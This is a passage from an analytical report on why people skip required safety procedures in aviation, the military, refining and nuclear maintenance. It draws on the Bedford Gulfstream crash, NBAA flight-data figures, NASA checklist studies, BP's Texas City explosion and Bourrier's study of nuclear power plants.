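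The Minot flight supports the case for strict procedures. Any one of the payload checks, done properly, would have revealed the warheads, and a crew at Barksdale found them by following the procedure. The Defense Science Board recommended tightening the rules by requiring a signed record of serial numbers at every handover and separate storage for harmless missiles.

Personal integrity also made some difference at Malmstrom, where about half the launch officers seem to have stayed out of the cheating under the same pressure. But "integrity first" was already official policy, and the cheating went on for two years until a drug investigation exposed it. Although the official pass mark was strict, the pressure to cheat came from an unofficial standard of 100 per cent, which made an honest score of 95 look like a failure.

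Army units could not have made up the missing 41 days by being more honest. In a survey of more than 20,000 members of the Army, 93 per cent said its values matched their own, so further instruction in those values would probably have changed little. If all commanders had reported the shortfall, headquarters would have had to respond, but a commander who reported it alone would have looked worse than the others.

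Wong and Gerras want both honesty and fewer requirements. They suggest that leaders aim for full compliance but accept reports of 85 per cent in some areas. This would be dangerous if the missing 15 per cent included checks like those at Minot. Headquarters would therefore have to say which requirements a unit must never skip, a decision the Army had in practice left to its captains.

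## Aircrews and aircraft mechanics who skipped required checks

Army company commanders skipped training because the year was too short for all of it. But the two pilots of a private jet that crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014 had time for the check they skipped. They had also skipped it on almost every earlier flight for which investigators had data.

### The crash at Bedford

The aircraft was a Gulfstream G-IV. When it is parked, a "gust lock" holds its control surfaces still so that wind can't damage them: the elevators, which raise and lower the nose; the ailerons, which roll the aircraft; and the rudder. The manufacturer's checklists require the crew to release the lock when they start the engines. Once the engines are running, one pilot moves each control as far as it will go in both directions to confirm that it is free. If the crew had done this check with the lock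 on, the controls would have stuck, and they would have found their mistake before leaving the parking area.

According to NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots neither released the control lock nor did the check. The cockpit recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the about 11 minutes between the passengers boarding and the jet reaching the runway. The throttles would not go fully forward at the start of the take-off, but the pilot flying engaged the automatic throttle and carried on. When he tried to lift the nose, he found the controls locked and said "lock is on" seven times in about 13 seconds.

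The crew could have stopped on the pavement if they had abandoned the take-off within about 11 seconds of his first remark. They started braking after ten seconds but did not cut the power for another four. The jet ran through the airport fence into a ravine and caught fire, and all seven people aboard died.

A workaround probably caused part of the delay. Some G-IV pilots who had forgotten to release the lock would briefly shut off hydraulic pressure to free it, instead of stopping and restarting the engines. Gulfstream had not approved this, but it worked when the aircraft was parked or taxiing slowly. One of the Bedford pilots apparently tried it at about 150 knots, when the force of the air on the elevators made the lock almost impossible to release by hand.

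The jet also carried a recorder with data from its previous 175 take-offs. The pilots had omitted a complete control check before 98 per cent of them, so they had done it properly only three or four times. NTSB investigators concluded that the omission was habitual and intentional. Both pilots were dead, so the investigators had to infer intent from the pattern, but forgetfulness seems unlikely to explain such a consistent record.

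### Why nobody noticed

Most of the usual explanations do not fit this crew well. The pilots had flown about 11,000 and 18,500 hours, and investigators found no sign of fatigue. Both had passed refresher training eight months earlier, where an instructor would not have accepted a missing control check. A relief pilot who had flown with one of them several years before said that pilot had done the full check every time, although from memory.

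That last detail suggests that the habit developed later, or only when the two men flew together. They had flown together for 84.5 per cent of the jet's hours in 2013 and all of them in 2014. The investigators thought that pilots who repeat a check for years without finding a fault may stop seeing the point of it. At a large airline, a pilot who drops a step will soon fly with a stranger who expects it, but two pilots who fly only with each other can both drop it without surprising either one. The investigators called this "procedural drift", but it is closer to the normalisation of deviance than to Snook's practical drift, because it happened within one crew.

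Their employer, SK Travel, had three staff: the two pilots and a flight attendant. The owners required pilots to complete every checklist and threatened to dismiss anyone who deliberately ignored procedures. The chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing this, was one of the two who skipped the check. Nobody reviewed the recorder data, and no qualified outsider regularly watched the pilots fly.

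SK Travel had nevertheless passed two voluntary safety audits under an international industry standard. The second, in 2012, placed it at "stage 2", for companies that had demonstrated an effective safety management system. The auditor wrote that "best practices are consistently employed in all facets of the program" and praised the team's shared safety culture. No flight was scheduled during the audit, so he relied on the pilots' annual simulator tests to assess their use of checklists. The investigators conceded that the pilots might well have behaved properly with an auditor aboard, so watching a flight might not have exposed the habit either. The audit illustrates why an assessed level of safety maturity is poor evidence of what people do at work.

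The aircraft also had a design fault. Gulfstream had intended a mechanical link to stop the throttles moving more than 6 degrees with the gust lock on, which would have kept the jet from gaining any real speed. In tests on nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times as far. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had approved the mechanism from engineering drawings without testing whether it worked. A working link would most likely have prevented the accident even though the crew never did the check.

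### The same check across 143,756 flights

The investigators found no figures on how often other business pilots skipped the check, so they asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) used anonymised recorder data from 2013 to 2015, covering 379 aircraft of more than 30 types. A check counted as complete only if the crew moved every required surface fully in each direction, allowing for sensor error.

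| Control check before take-off | Flights | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 118,375 | 82.3 |
| Partial | 22,458 | 15.6 |
| None | 2,923 | 2.0 |

Bedford was therefore an extreme case of a common lapse. The true rate across business aviation could be higher, because only about 1 per cent of operators had a programme for monitoring flight data. Those operators are probably more careful than average, and their pilots know that someone may check the data.

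NBAA blamed complacency and a lack of discipline. That may explain the 2 per cent of flights with no check at all, but it is a less convincing explanation for the partial checks. The team noticed that manufacturers described the check in different ways, and asked them for clearer instructions. Pilots who move the controls most of the way, or leave out the spoilers on the wings, may think they have complied.

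NBAA published only totals, which don't show whether the missing checks came from a few crews or from many. The aircraft averaged about 379 flights each over the three years, so eight aircraft whose crews never did the check could account for all 2,923 flights without one. The total would be the same if every crew in the fleet forgot the check once in 50 flights. Operators would need to confront particular pilots in the first case, but a better reminder might be enough in the second.

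News that seven people had died because a crew skipped this check seems to have had little lasting effect on pilots as a whole. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80 per cent before the accident and 1.47 per cent afterwards, though an unusually bad January in 2013 (6.29 per cent) had pushed up the earlier average. By December 2015 the share was back to about 2 per cent. The combined rate of partial and missing checks hardly changed. It was 17.66 per cent before the release of the final accident report and 17.58 per cent in the three months after it.

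Recorder data are much better evidence than pilots' own accounts or an auditor's impression, because the recorder runs on every flight and a crew cannot falsely record a check as done. But a recorder captures only what sensors measure, such as rudder movement. It does not show whether anyone was reading the checklist or why a pilot skipped a step.

### What observers see from the cockpit

Airlines fill part of this gap with line operations safety audits (LOSAs), in which a trained observer sits in the spare cockpit seat on ordinary flights and records threats, errors and departures from procedure. The observer is there to learn how the airline's flights normally run, not to test the crew. Like other direct observation, these audits probably underestimate deliberate shortcuts.

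Observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49 per cent of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, according to figures from the magazine *AeroSafety World* cited by NTSB investigators. In the same data, crews who deliberately departed from a procedure were substantially more likely to make other errors later in the flight. Skipping a step could cause later errors by removing a safeguard, but rushed or generally careless crews would also skip more steps and make more errors. These explanations are hard to separate using the audit data.

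The 49 per cent figure covers everything from trivial short cuts to serious ones. If about half of all uneventful flights include a violation, finding one before a crash is weak evidence that it caused the crash, unless investigators can show, as they could at Bedford, what following the procedure would have prevented. Investigators often find that a crew had broken a procedure before crashing, and readers of accident reports tend to take the violation as the cause.

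Most airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is still "unstable" at a set height, for instance because it is flying too fast. Airline recorder data cited by the investigators indicated that crews continued 97 per cent of such approaches. When non-compliance is this common, blaming individual crews makes little sense. Either the limit is stricter than pilots think necessary, or airlines reward them for landing on time.

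### The NASA study of checklists and monitoring

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) used a similar method to study the lapses in more detail. Berman, an airline pilot, rode on 60 flights at three airlines, 39 of them as part of a LOSA. On the other 21, crews received a letter signed by management and the pilots' union. He tried to record every departure from the airline's manual, however small, and counted 899, or about 15 a flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and of the other pilot's actions), and 314 the flying itself.

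One airline's checklists had 197 items, and a crew could deviate from the procedure in several ways on each, so the researchers estimated that crews deviated on well under 1 per cent of opportunities. An earlier study of 314 flights by LOSA observers had found only 1.84 errors a flight. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how small a lapse the observers chose to record, which makes totals from different studies hard to compare.

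Dismukes and Berman did not separate slips from violations, because Berman usually couldn't tell which he was seeing. In 43 cases, for example, a pilot gave the right answer to a checklist item without looking at it, or confirmed a setting that was wrong. The pilot might have skipped the check deliberately, or might have looked at the switch and seen what he expected after hundreds of flights on which it had been correct. Running a checklist from memory, which happened 17 times, is a clearer violation, though the researchers point out that pilots find it slow and awkward to read out a list they know by heart.

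Some lapses pointed to a problem with the procedure. Pilots are supposed to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned height. They were late or silent about a third of the time, often because an automatic chime sounds at the same moment. The researchers doubted that telling pilots to try harder would change much, and suggested that airlines consider revising the call. At one airline, most crews performed one checklist differently from the prescribed method, which suggests that the method did not suit the work.

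The two pilots are meant to catch each other's mistakes, but crews corrected only 18 per cent of the lapses. In an earlier simulator study, crews had detected and dealt with 63 per cent of errors. Berman counted more trivial lapses, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that good teamwork in a simulator is an unreliable guide to ordinary flights. When the first officer, the junior pilot, was flying, captains corrected 27.9 per cent of the first officer's lapses. When the captain was flying, first officers corrected 12.1 per cent of the captain's lapses. First officers may have noticed fewer lapses, or noticed them and kept quiet, as junior nurses did when doctors skipped a step in inserting a central line.

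Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 errors a flight, compared with 13.9 for crews who had flown together for a day or more. Familiarity could still have led to the habit at Bedford, because the two findings are about different failures. New partners had trouble mainly with the flying tasks, which depend on coordination. Long-standing partners coordinate better, but they can also agree, without discussing it, to stop doing a check. An airline that rotates its crews accepts more coordination errors in exchange for fewer skipped checks.

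Some crews also seem to be more prone to lapses than others. Berman saw two checklist lapses or fewer on 31 flights and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews who made many lapses before take-off tended to make many afterwards. Flights running late were no worse than punctual ones, and pilots new to their position did as well as the others, although all three airlines hired only experienced people.

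In a sample of 31 flights, 89 per cent of lapses had no visible effect, while about 9 per cent left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed. A pilot therefore gets very little feedback from skipping a step, and the danger shows up only over a great many flights. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that, of 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 attributed mainly to crew error, five involved a crew that forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

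### Mechanics and the crews who rely on them

Mechanics are harder to study than aircrews because their work isn't captured by anything like a flight recorder. Often the only record of a job is the signature of the person who did it, and the Minot flight and the Army's training reports showed that a signature can be poor evidence that the work was done.

The work of mechanics and pilots also overlaps, so each group has a reason to trust the other's checks. In August 2005 a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios took off with its cabin pressure control set to manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it that way. The airline's procedures required the pilots to return it to automatic, but Dismukes and Berman recount that they missed it in their preflight preparations and again in two checklists. When a warning sounded, the pilots mistook it for a different one and kept climbing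 until they lost consciousness. The aircraft flew on by autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people aboard died. The crew's checks were meant to catch this kind of mistake, and the failure to catch it looks more like a series of slips than a deliberate short cut.

A confusing manual can also lead a mechanic to weaken a safeguard without breaking a rule. The G-IV's maintenance manual had two sets of instructions for adjusting the throttle assembly, because Gulfstream had fitted two versions of it. A mechanic who used the wrong set could leave the throttles even freer to move with the gust lock on. NTSB investigators did not find that this had happened at Bedford.

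### Confidential reporting, immunity and discipline

Airlines and regulators also ask staff to report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and others can report confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for those who broke a rule on purpose. These reports reveal problems that have not yet caused an accident. Dismukes and Berman did their study partly because of numerous reports of crews who had abandoned a take-off when an alarm warned them that a control was wrongly set.

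Supporters of immunity argue that people will hide mistakes if they expect punishment, as missile officers at Malmstrom did. Supporters of discipline argue that passengers have no say in whether a pilot does the control check, and that a pilot who knowingly skips it should not escape punishment by filling in a form. Exempting only honest mistakes is a reasonable compromise. SK Travel's manual took the same approach, promising to investigate reports without punishing anyone.

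This compromise depends on telling a slip from a violation, and even an experienced observer sitting behind the crew often could not. A single missed check at Bedford would have been ambiguous too, but investigators could tell which it was because they had records of 175 take-offs. A company that wants to discipline people fairly therefore has a strong reason to look at patterns over many flights.

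Even with immunity, people report only what they see as a problem, and a crew that has skipped a check for years no longer sees the omission as one. SK Travel's auditor praised its managers for encouraging staff to report hazards openly, but probably only the two pilots knew about the skipped checks. Routine review of flight data would have revealed the habit within weeks.

Pilots' willingness to share such data depends partly on how their employers will use it. NBAA's team could assemble figures from 379 aircraft because operators had removed the identifying details. As a result, the association could tell its members how common the lapse was, but could not warn the particular crews who never did the check. An operator that reviews its own recordings can warn its crews, provided the reviewer is not also one of the pilots.

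## BP's five American refineries after the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. It happened during the start-up of a unit that operators regularly ran outside its written limits. Computers stored readings from every start-up, but nobody reviewed them until people had died, as with the data from the recorder on the jet that crashed at Bedford. An outside panel later examined this refinery and BP's four others in the United States, in California, Indiana, Ohio and Washington state. Its findings help to distinguish what a refinery's own managers can do from what their head office decides.

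### The start-up on 23 March 2005

The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board's staff conducted 370 interviews and examined five years of computer records.

The accident began in a 52-metre tower that separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts. The crew was restarting it after maintenance. A gauge measured the level of the liquid, but only in the bottom 2.7 metres. The procedure required staff to:

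1. Test the alarms, instruments and control valves.
2. Pump in liquid until the gauge read 50 per cent, a depth of about two metres.
3. Set the outlet valve to automatic, so that heavy liquid flowed out to storage and the level held steady.
4. Heat the liquid slowly.

The night shift filled the tower until the gauge read 99 per cent. The true level was about four metres, already above the gauge's range. The night crew then stopped and left the rest to the day shift, an interruption the procedure did not cover. The operator who had filled the tower went home about an hour early, and the log contained one vague line about his work.

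In the morning, operators misunderstood one another about which storage tanks were full. The day operator at the control panel believed he had orders not to send heavy liquid to storage, so he closed the outlet valve. For more than three hours the crew pumped liquid into the tower and let none out. At 1.04 pm the gauge read 78 per cent and falling, but the liquid stood 48 metres high. It soon spilled into a pipe at the top, the rising pressure opened the relief valves, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour.

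All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers, and none was needed for the start-up. BP had placed the nearest trailer 37 metres from the drum below the stack. A formal safety review before the start-up should have confirmed that everyone who wasn't needed had left the area. Nobody held the review, and the coordinator responsible for it did not know it was required.

### Eighteen earlier start-ups

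The unit had started up 19 times since April 2000, including the start-up that ended in the explosion. Operators filled the tower beyond the gauge's range in 15 of those start-ups, and in eight they kept the level there for more than an hour. Pressure exceeded its alarm limit in 14. Level and pressure both stayed within bounds in only one start-up. BP had not treated any of the 18 start-ups before the explosion as abnormal.

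The operators overfilled because the level tended to swing sharply during a start-up. If it dropped too far, liquid would stop flowing to a furnace, which could damage the furnace or halt the start-up. The procedure had no instructions for handling the swings, so experienced operators taught newer ones to keep the level high. The high-level alarm went off 65 times over the 19 start-ups, compared with nine times for the low-level alarm.

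This was a sensible response to the danger the operators knew about. They knew much less about the danger of too much liquid, because neither their training nor the unit's list of safe operating limits covered it. Once they filled past the gauge's range, even a working gauge could not have shown whether the tower held three metres of liquid or forty. BP had reason to know the risk, because another tower in the same unit had overfilled in 1994, under the refinery's previous owner, Amoco. A faulty gauge had misled the operators then too.

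Following the procedure would have prevented the explosion, as BP emphasised afterwards, but managers had given operators little reason to treat the procedure as binding. Managers certified it as up to date every year, although the equipment had changed. It was described in its own text as a "guide", and operators could write "not applicable" beside any step. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, who compared blaming accidents on human failing to blaming falls on gravity.

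Habit explains why a reading of 99 per cent alarmed nobody, much as the normalisation of deviance led NASA managers to accept eroded seals. The condition of the equipment and the crew does more to explain why an experienced operator left the outlet shut for three hours.

### Faulty instruments and a tired crew

Before the start-up, operations staff had reported that the level gauge needed repair, but supervisors decided there was too little time to fix it during the shutdown. A glass panel for viewing the liquid directly was too dirty to use, and a second high-level alarm failed to sound. On the day before the explosion, technicians had begun testing alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time to finish. The supervisor then initialled the procedure to record the checks as complete.

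The control screens made the mistake harder to spot. One screen showed the flow of liquid into the unit and another showed the flow out, but neither calculated the difference, and nobody had trained the operator to calculate it himself. The tower also had no automatic cut-off for a high liquid level, so its safety depended on the crew noticing the problem.

By then the crew had worked a long run of 12-hour shifts. The day operator at the panel was on his 29th consecutive day and was sleeping about an hour and a half less each night than on his normal schedule. A colleague was on his 37th consecutive day.

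29 × 1.5 = 43.5 hours of lost sleep

He said he felt best on seven hours a night, so he had lost the equivalent of about six full nights of sleep. The investigators inferred that fatigue probably contributed, based on the schedule and the crew's repeated attempts to relieve spikes in pressure without working out what was causing them. Fatigue explains the failure to diagnose the problem better than it explains the overfilling, which had been common for years.

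The panel operator also ran two other units. BP had estimated that running all three in steady conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, which left him an hour and a half for the extra work of a start-up. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second panel operator during start-ups, and a supervisor had repeated the request five months before the explosion. On the day of the explosion, the only supervisor who knew the unit left for a family emergency. Two technicians who also knew it were working elsewhere in the refinery.

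Between 1998 and 2004, BP also halved the budget of the department that trained staff at Texas City and neighbouring plants, from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and cut the department from 28 people to eight. Cheaper computer lessons replaced much of the classroom teaching, but they mostly tested facts and gave operators little practice in diagnosing faults. The department had asked for simulators from 2000 onwards, and its head later said that cost had been the main objection.

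### Why a good injury record was misleading

Refineries distinguish between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are much rarer but can kill many people at once. A refinery can get better at preventing falls while corrosion in its pipes makes a leak more likely.

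BP judged safety mainly by the injury rate, the number of recorded injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, leaves deaths out of this rate. BP included them, but counted a death the same as any other recorded injury. A refinery with 2,000 full-time workers would therefore have the same rate, 1 per 100, in a year with 20 injuries and no deaths as in a year with 17 injuries and three deaths in a fire.

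- First year: 20 ÷ 2,000 × 100 = 1.0
- Second year, by BP's method: (17 + 3) ÷ 2,000 × 100 = 1.0
- Second year, by OSHA's method: 17 ÷ 2,000 × 100 = 0.85

BP's figure would show no change and OSHA's would show an improvement.

In July 2004, Texas City's managers reported the site's lowest injury rate ever, yet three workers died in accidents that year. Leaks and other escapes of material from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. A senior BP safety executive told investigators that the company's leaders had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving. OSHA could miss similar dangers because it concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates.

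BP also paid people according to these figures. Cost targets determined half of the refinery's bonus and safety determined a tenth. In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the bonus formula. The formula had previously included how many process safety tasks staff completed on time, such as fixes recommended after an accident. BP dropped that measure in 2003, and the completion rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. The timing supports his explanation, although tight budgets could also have delayed the work.

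Restoring process safety to the bonus would have only partly solved the problem, because half the bonus would still have been tied to costs and a manager could gain more by postponing a repair than by making it. Paying for completed tasks can also encourage people to sign for work they have not done, as Army officers did with required training. At Texas City, one employee's records listed all operator appraisals as complete, but an audit found that only a quarter of the unit's operators received one each year.

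Many of the refinery's workers feared a major accident despite its low injury rate. In late 2004 the refinery's head commissioned a consultancy, the Telos Group, to study its safety culture. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. The consultants had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the people "closest to the valve". Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about explosions. The refinery's head accepted the findings, but six days before the explosion he told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

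### What the Baker Panel found at the five sites

After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of all its American refineries. James Baker, a former U.S. Secretary of State, chaired the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel. Its members and staff visited the refineries, interviewed workers and managers, and surveyed the workforce. Technical consultants reviewed each site's process safety.

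The refineries differed most clearly in how freely people could raise concerns. The Panel described Cherry Point, in Washington state, as having a "very positive, open, and trusting environment". Carson, in California, was generally similar. At Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, BP had not established trust or good communication between managers and workers, although the Panel thought things were improving at Texas City and Whiting.

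Even so, the Panel found poor operating discipline, tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about major hazards at all five refineries, including Cherry Point. Trust makes it easier for staff to report a broken gauge, but someone still has to repair it and insist that the correct level is maintained. The Panel also found that corporate systems did not ensure timely equipment inspections or investigations of near misses at the five sites.

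The comparison is limited because the Panel did its assessment in 2006, when Texas City was under intense scrutiny. The Panel's description may therefore make the refinery look better than it was before the explosion.

The sites' histories further complicate the comparison. BP had only one North American refinery in 1998 and acquired the other four through its mergers with Amoco and ARCO. Cherry Point and Carson came from ARCO in 2000, so BP did not yet own them when it ordered deep cuts in 1999. Their better atmosphere could reflect good local managers, or they could have inherited it from ARCO. Cherry Point also had simulators, which reportedly improved its operators' knowledge. The Panel's comparison cannot separate these influences.

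### Local leaders and corporate budgets

The cuts at Texas City began well before BP took over. An internal analysis in 2002 found that maintenance spending had fallen by 41 per cent during the 1990s, and attributed the refinery's poor condition to this. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by another 25 per cent, and Texas City cut its costs by 23 per cent in a year. The leader of another refinery thought the target was unsafe after so many earlier cuts and refused to meet it in full.

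That refusal shows that a local leader had some freedom to resist. Texas City's head used some of that freedom in late 2004, when BP demanded a further 25 per cent cut, this time in capital spending. He argued that the cut was too deep for a refinery in that condition, and won back less than half of the money. Texas City had just earned more than $1 billion in a year, the most of any BP refinery, so BP could have afforded to spend more there.

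The Baker Panel did not have enough evidence to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work to save costs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and pressure for production had impaired process safety. These positions are compatible, because a budget cut can leave a gauge unrepaired without anyone intending to make the refinery less safe. BP's own documents support the Board's conclusion well, and several written before the explosion contained warnings about this effect.

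High turnover among plant managers made it easier to postpone spending. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the Panel's review, five of them from 2001 to 2003. The Telos consultants noted that managers could save money on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

Local managers still bear a good deal of the responsibility. Without spending much more money, they could have moved the trailers, insisted on a proper handover between shifts and assigned one of the experienced technicians to the start-up. They also had access to the records of earlier start-ups. Budgets explain the thin staffing, poor training and neglected equipment better than they explain these failures.

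Lax leadership was only part of the trouble. In 2004, the refinery's head promised a "culture of discipline", with punishment for people who deliberately broke safety rules. The campaign concentrated on personal safety and did nothing about the routine overfilling of the tower. It may also have made people less willing to report problems, since the refinery's 2005 safety plan said staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. A strict leader can make staff follow rules more closely, but the benefit depends heavily on which rules the leader watches.

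### What changed afterwards

OSHA found 301 serious and wilful violations at Texas City and fined BP $21 million, its largest fine at the time. OSHA did not comprehensively inspect the refinery's other 29 process units. Operators at BP's Whiting refinery had evidently not yet learned the lesson of Texas City in December 2005, nine months after the explosion, when they overfilled another distillation tower during a start-up. The tower's outlet was closed and its newly installed level gauge had failed. Flames shot out of two furnaces.

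The trade magazine Reliable Plant reported in January 2007 that BP would implement the Baker Panel's recommendations. Two months later, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a board member with expertise in process safety, improve incident reporting and adopt better measures of process safety. The Panel had already noted increases in funding and staff and a more visible commitment from senior executives, but it was too early to tell whether these would last.

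In 2009 OSHA proposed a further $87 million in penalties against BP over Texas City, mostly for hazards that it said the company had agreed to fix after the explosion but had not. BP disputed this, but in 2010 it agreed to pay more than $50 million.

AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that recipients had satisfactorily addressed 25 of the Chemical Safety Board's 26 recommendations. This is evidence that companies, regulators and industry bodies responded, but a new policy or guideline can satisfy a recommendation without changing what operators do during a start-up.

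Changes to buildings are easier to verify, and a thick wall protects the people behind it even when someone else has skipped a step. A refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, owned by Husky Energy, moved contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s, and from 2013 it required blast-resistant ones during maintenance shutdowns. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended such protection after Texas City. When the refinery exploded in 2018, one operator was in a thick-walled control room, and he later told investigators that he had happened to be in a good spot.

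## Four nuclear power plants and the power to change a procedure

Operators at Texas City taught one another a way round a gap in their start-up procedure. Maintenance crews at nuclear power plants find similar gaps, because no one can write instructions that cover every worn part or seized bolt. Crews at two American plants in the early 1990s still seem to have followed their procedures closely. *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) describes how those plants let people change a faulty instruction while the job was under way.

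Mathilde Bourrier, a French sociologist, studied two plants in France and two in the United States. Her thesis, *Une analyse stratégique de la fiabilité organisationnelle* (1996), covers maintenance at all four. The article concentrates on the American plants, which she studied in 1992 and 1993 and calls A1 and A2. It briefly compares them with one French plant and contains very little about the other.

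### Watching crews during a shutdown

Bourrier studied scheduled outages, when a plant stops generating power so that crews can refuel the reactor, repair equipment and carry out legally required tests. Crews have to complete hundreds of jobs on a tight schedule, because a longer outage costs the owner revenue. Some cooling systems must keep running throughout, so crews need permission from the plant's operators before they touch any equipment.

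Both American plants demanded "verbatim compliance" with detailed written procedures. If a procedure contained a mistake, following it could be dangerous, but departing from it could get crews into trouble with their managers and the regulator.

Bourrier interviewed staff and observed their work and meetings. She used strategic analysis, an approach developed by the sociologists Michel Crozier and Erhard Friedberg. It treats an organisation as a political system whose members bargain over rules and exploit gaps in them. According to this theory, workers never strictly obey formal rules. She reports that workers at both American plants did comply, and this finding is more convincing because her theory had led her to expect otherwise.

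However, she did not publish a count of departures from procedure. A count as detailed as Dismukes and Berman's for airline crews might have shown many small lapses at A1 and A2 too.

### One faulty instruction at three plants

Suppose a mechanic rebuilding a pump finds that the gasket specified in the procedure does not fit. This example is invented, but Bourrier describes what would happen next at each American plant.

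At A1, the correction would go through an engineer:

1. The mechanic stops and tells the foreman. Neither of them has the authority to change the procedure.
2. The foreman asks a section engineer for help. A1 had as many section engineers as foremen, and during an outage the engineers worked in the foremen's offices.
3. The engineer changes the procedure, and both the engineer and the foreman sign the change.
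4. The mechanic finishes the job using the corrected procedure.

Bourrier found that this usually took very little time.

At A2, the foreman would decide that the procedure needed changing and write the new version with the crew, without relying on engineers. If the pump was classed as "Important For Safety", a committee of senior managers had to approve the change first. The committee met most mornings and could hold an extra meeting for urgent jobs. It also reviewed changes to procedures for other equipment, but the crew apparently did not have to wait for its approval for those changes. A mechanic at A2 told Bourrier that anyone who failed to follow a procedure was in "big trouble", and so "most of the time we need to change it".

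At the French plant, the mechanic would probably have fitted the right gasket and said nothing. Managers there left gaps in the procedures and tacitly relied on workers to fill them. The job would still get done, but the next mechanic might find the same wrong instruction, and anyone who later read the paperwork could think the instruction had worked.

Workers at the French plant quietly adjusted procedures rather than openly defying them, and the plant had an impressive record of safety and productivity. None of the three plants Bourrier describes in the article is a clear case of crews routinely breaking important rules, so her comparison is better evidence about how workers deal with imperfect procedures than about what causes dangerous violations.

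### What quick correction required

The two American plants had similar technology and the same regulator, but they organised their outages very differently.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning staff | Almost 100 | 37 |
| Preparation for an outage | 18 months of detailed work, with the schedule frozen four months ahead | An overall plan by a small team |
| Who could rewrite a procedure | Section engineers | Foremen, with their crews |
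| Who inspected the work | Usually outside contractors | The plant's own technicians, who volunteered for a week at a time |

A1 needed many engineers and planners to correct procedures quickly. A2 needed fewer planners, but its senior managers had to be available almost all the time. If a plant copied A1's strict rules without similar engineering support, its crews would have to wait for corrections. Bourrier thought that A1 could not have coped with surprises during an outage without so much support.

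A1's system also discouraged initiative. Managers did not want crews to suggest improvements during an outage, even good ones, because departments had spent months bargaining over the schedule. Workers accepted this partly because their union also opposed their doing work outside their defined jobs. A technician who found a leak was supposed to report it to the foreman, though he could shut a valve himself in an emergency. Bourrier contrasts such arrangements with those on US Navy aircraft carriers, where earlier research found that any deck hand could stop operations and would be praised even for a false alarm.

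At A2, the managers' committee paid less attention to the technical details of a change than to how the foreman and crew had decided they needed it. This probably saved time and encouraged crews to think their changes through. It could also have led the committee to accept a technically bad change, especially if approval became routine, as it did when US Navy headquarters waived expired certifications. Bourrier did not check afterwards how many of the changes were mistakes.

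Inspectors may also have contributed to compliance. At A1 they both judged the work and advised crews who were stuck, and workers usually accepted them as colleagues. This is some evidence against Goedken and colleagues' recommendation that hospitals separate coaches from auditors. A2's inspectors came from the crews they inspected, but reported to the head of quality control during their week in the job. They told Bourrier that they knew the plant too well for anyone to hide bad work from them, though inspectors would probably say so whether or not it was true.

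### Did quick correction cause compliance?

Bourrier argues that a plant demanding exact compliance must either give crews explicit room for judgement or have the means to change procedures in real time. Managers at A2 wanted quick approval because workers who expected a delay might find their own ways to keep to the schedule. Bourrier notes that workers at the French plant had done this. This is the article's most direct evidence that slow correction leads to workarounds, but she gives no figures for how long changes took at any plant.

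She also says the French workers filled the gaps because managers barely acknowledged their skills, and this was the only reasonable way for them to look competent and keep some independence. Faster corrections would have removed the schedule pressure but not this motive. A2's approach might have suited these workers, because it gave crews official credit for improving a procedure. They might have found A1's approach frustrating, however quickly its engineers responded.

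National culture could also explain the difference, since both plants where Bourrier found close compliance were American. French workers may have thought differently about written rules or their craft, and the French plant also had a different regulator. The American plants show that compliance is possible under two very different systems in the same country. But both corrected procedures quickly, so comparing them cannot show how slow corrections would have affected compliance. To separate the effect of speed from that of nationality, researchers would need to study an American plant that corrected procedures slowly or a French one that corrected them quickly.

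Discipline probably mattered too, judging by the A2 mechanic's remark about "big trouble". He responded to that threat by asking for a change because A2 had a workable way to make one. Army company commanders under strict demands filed false reports instead, because they had no acceptable way to admit a shortfall. Punishment may therefore work better when people can also correct a bad rule, though Bourrier's plants do not show what punishment or the power to correct rules would achieve alone.

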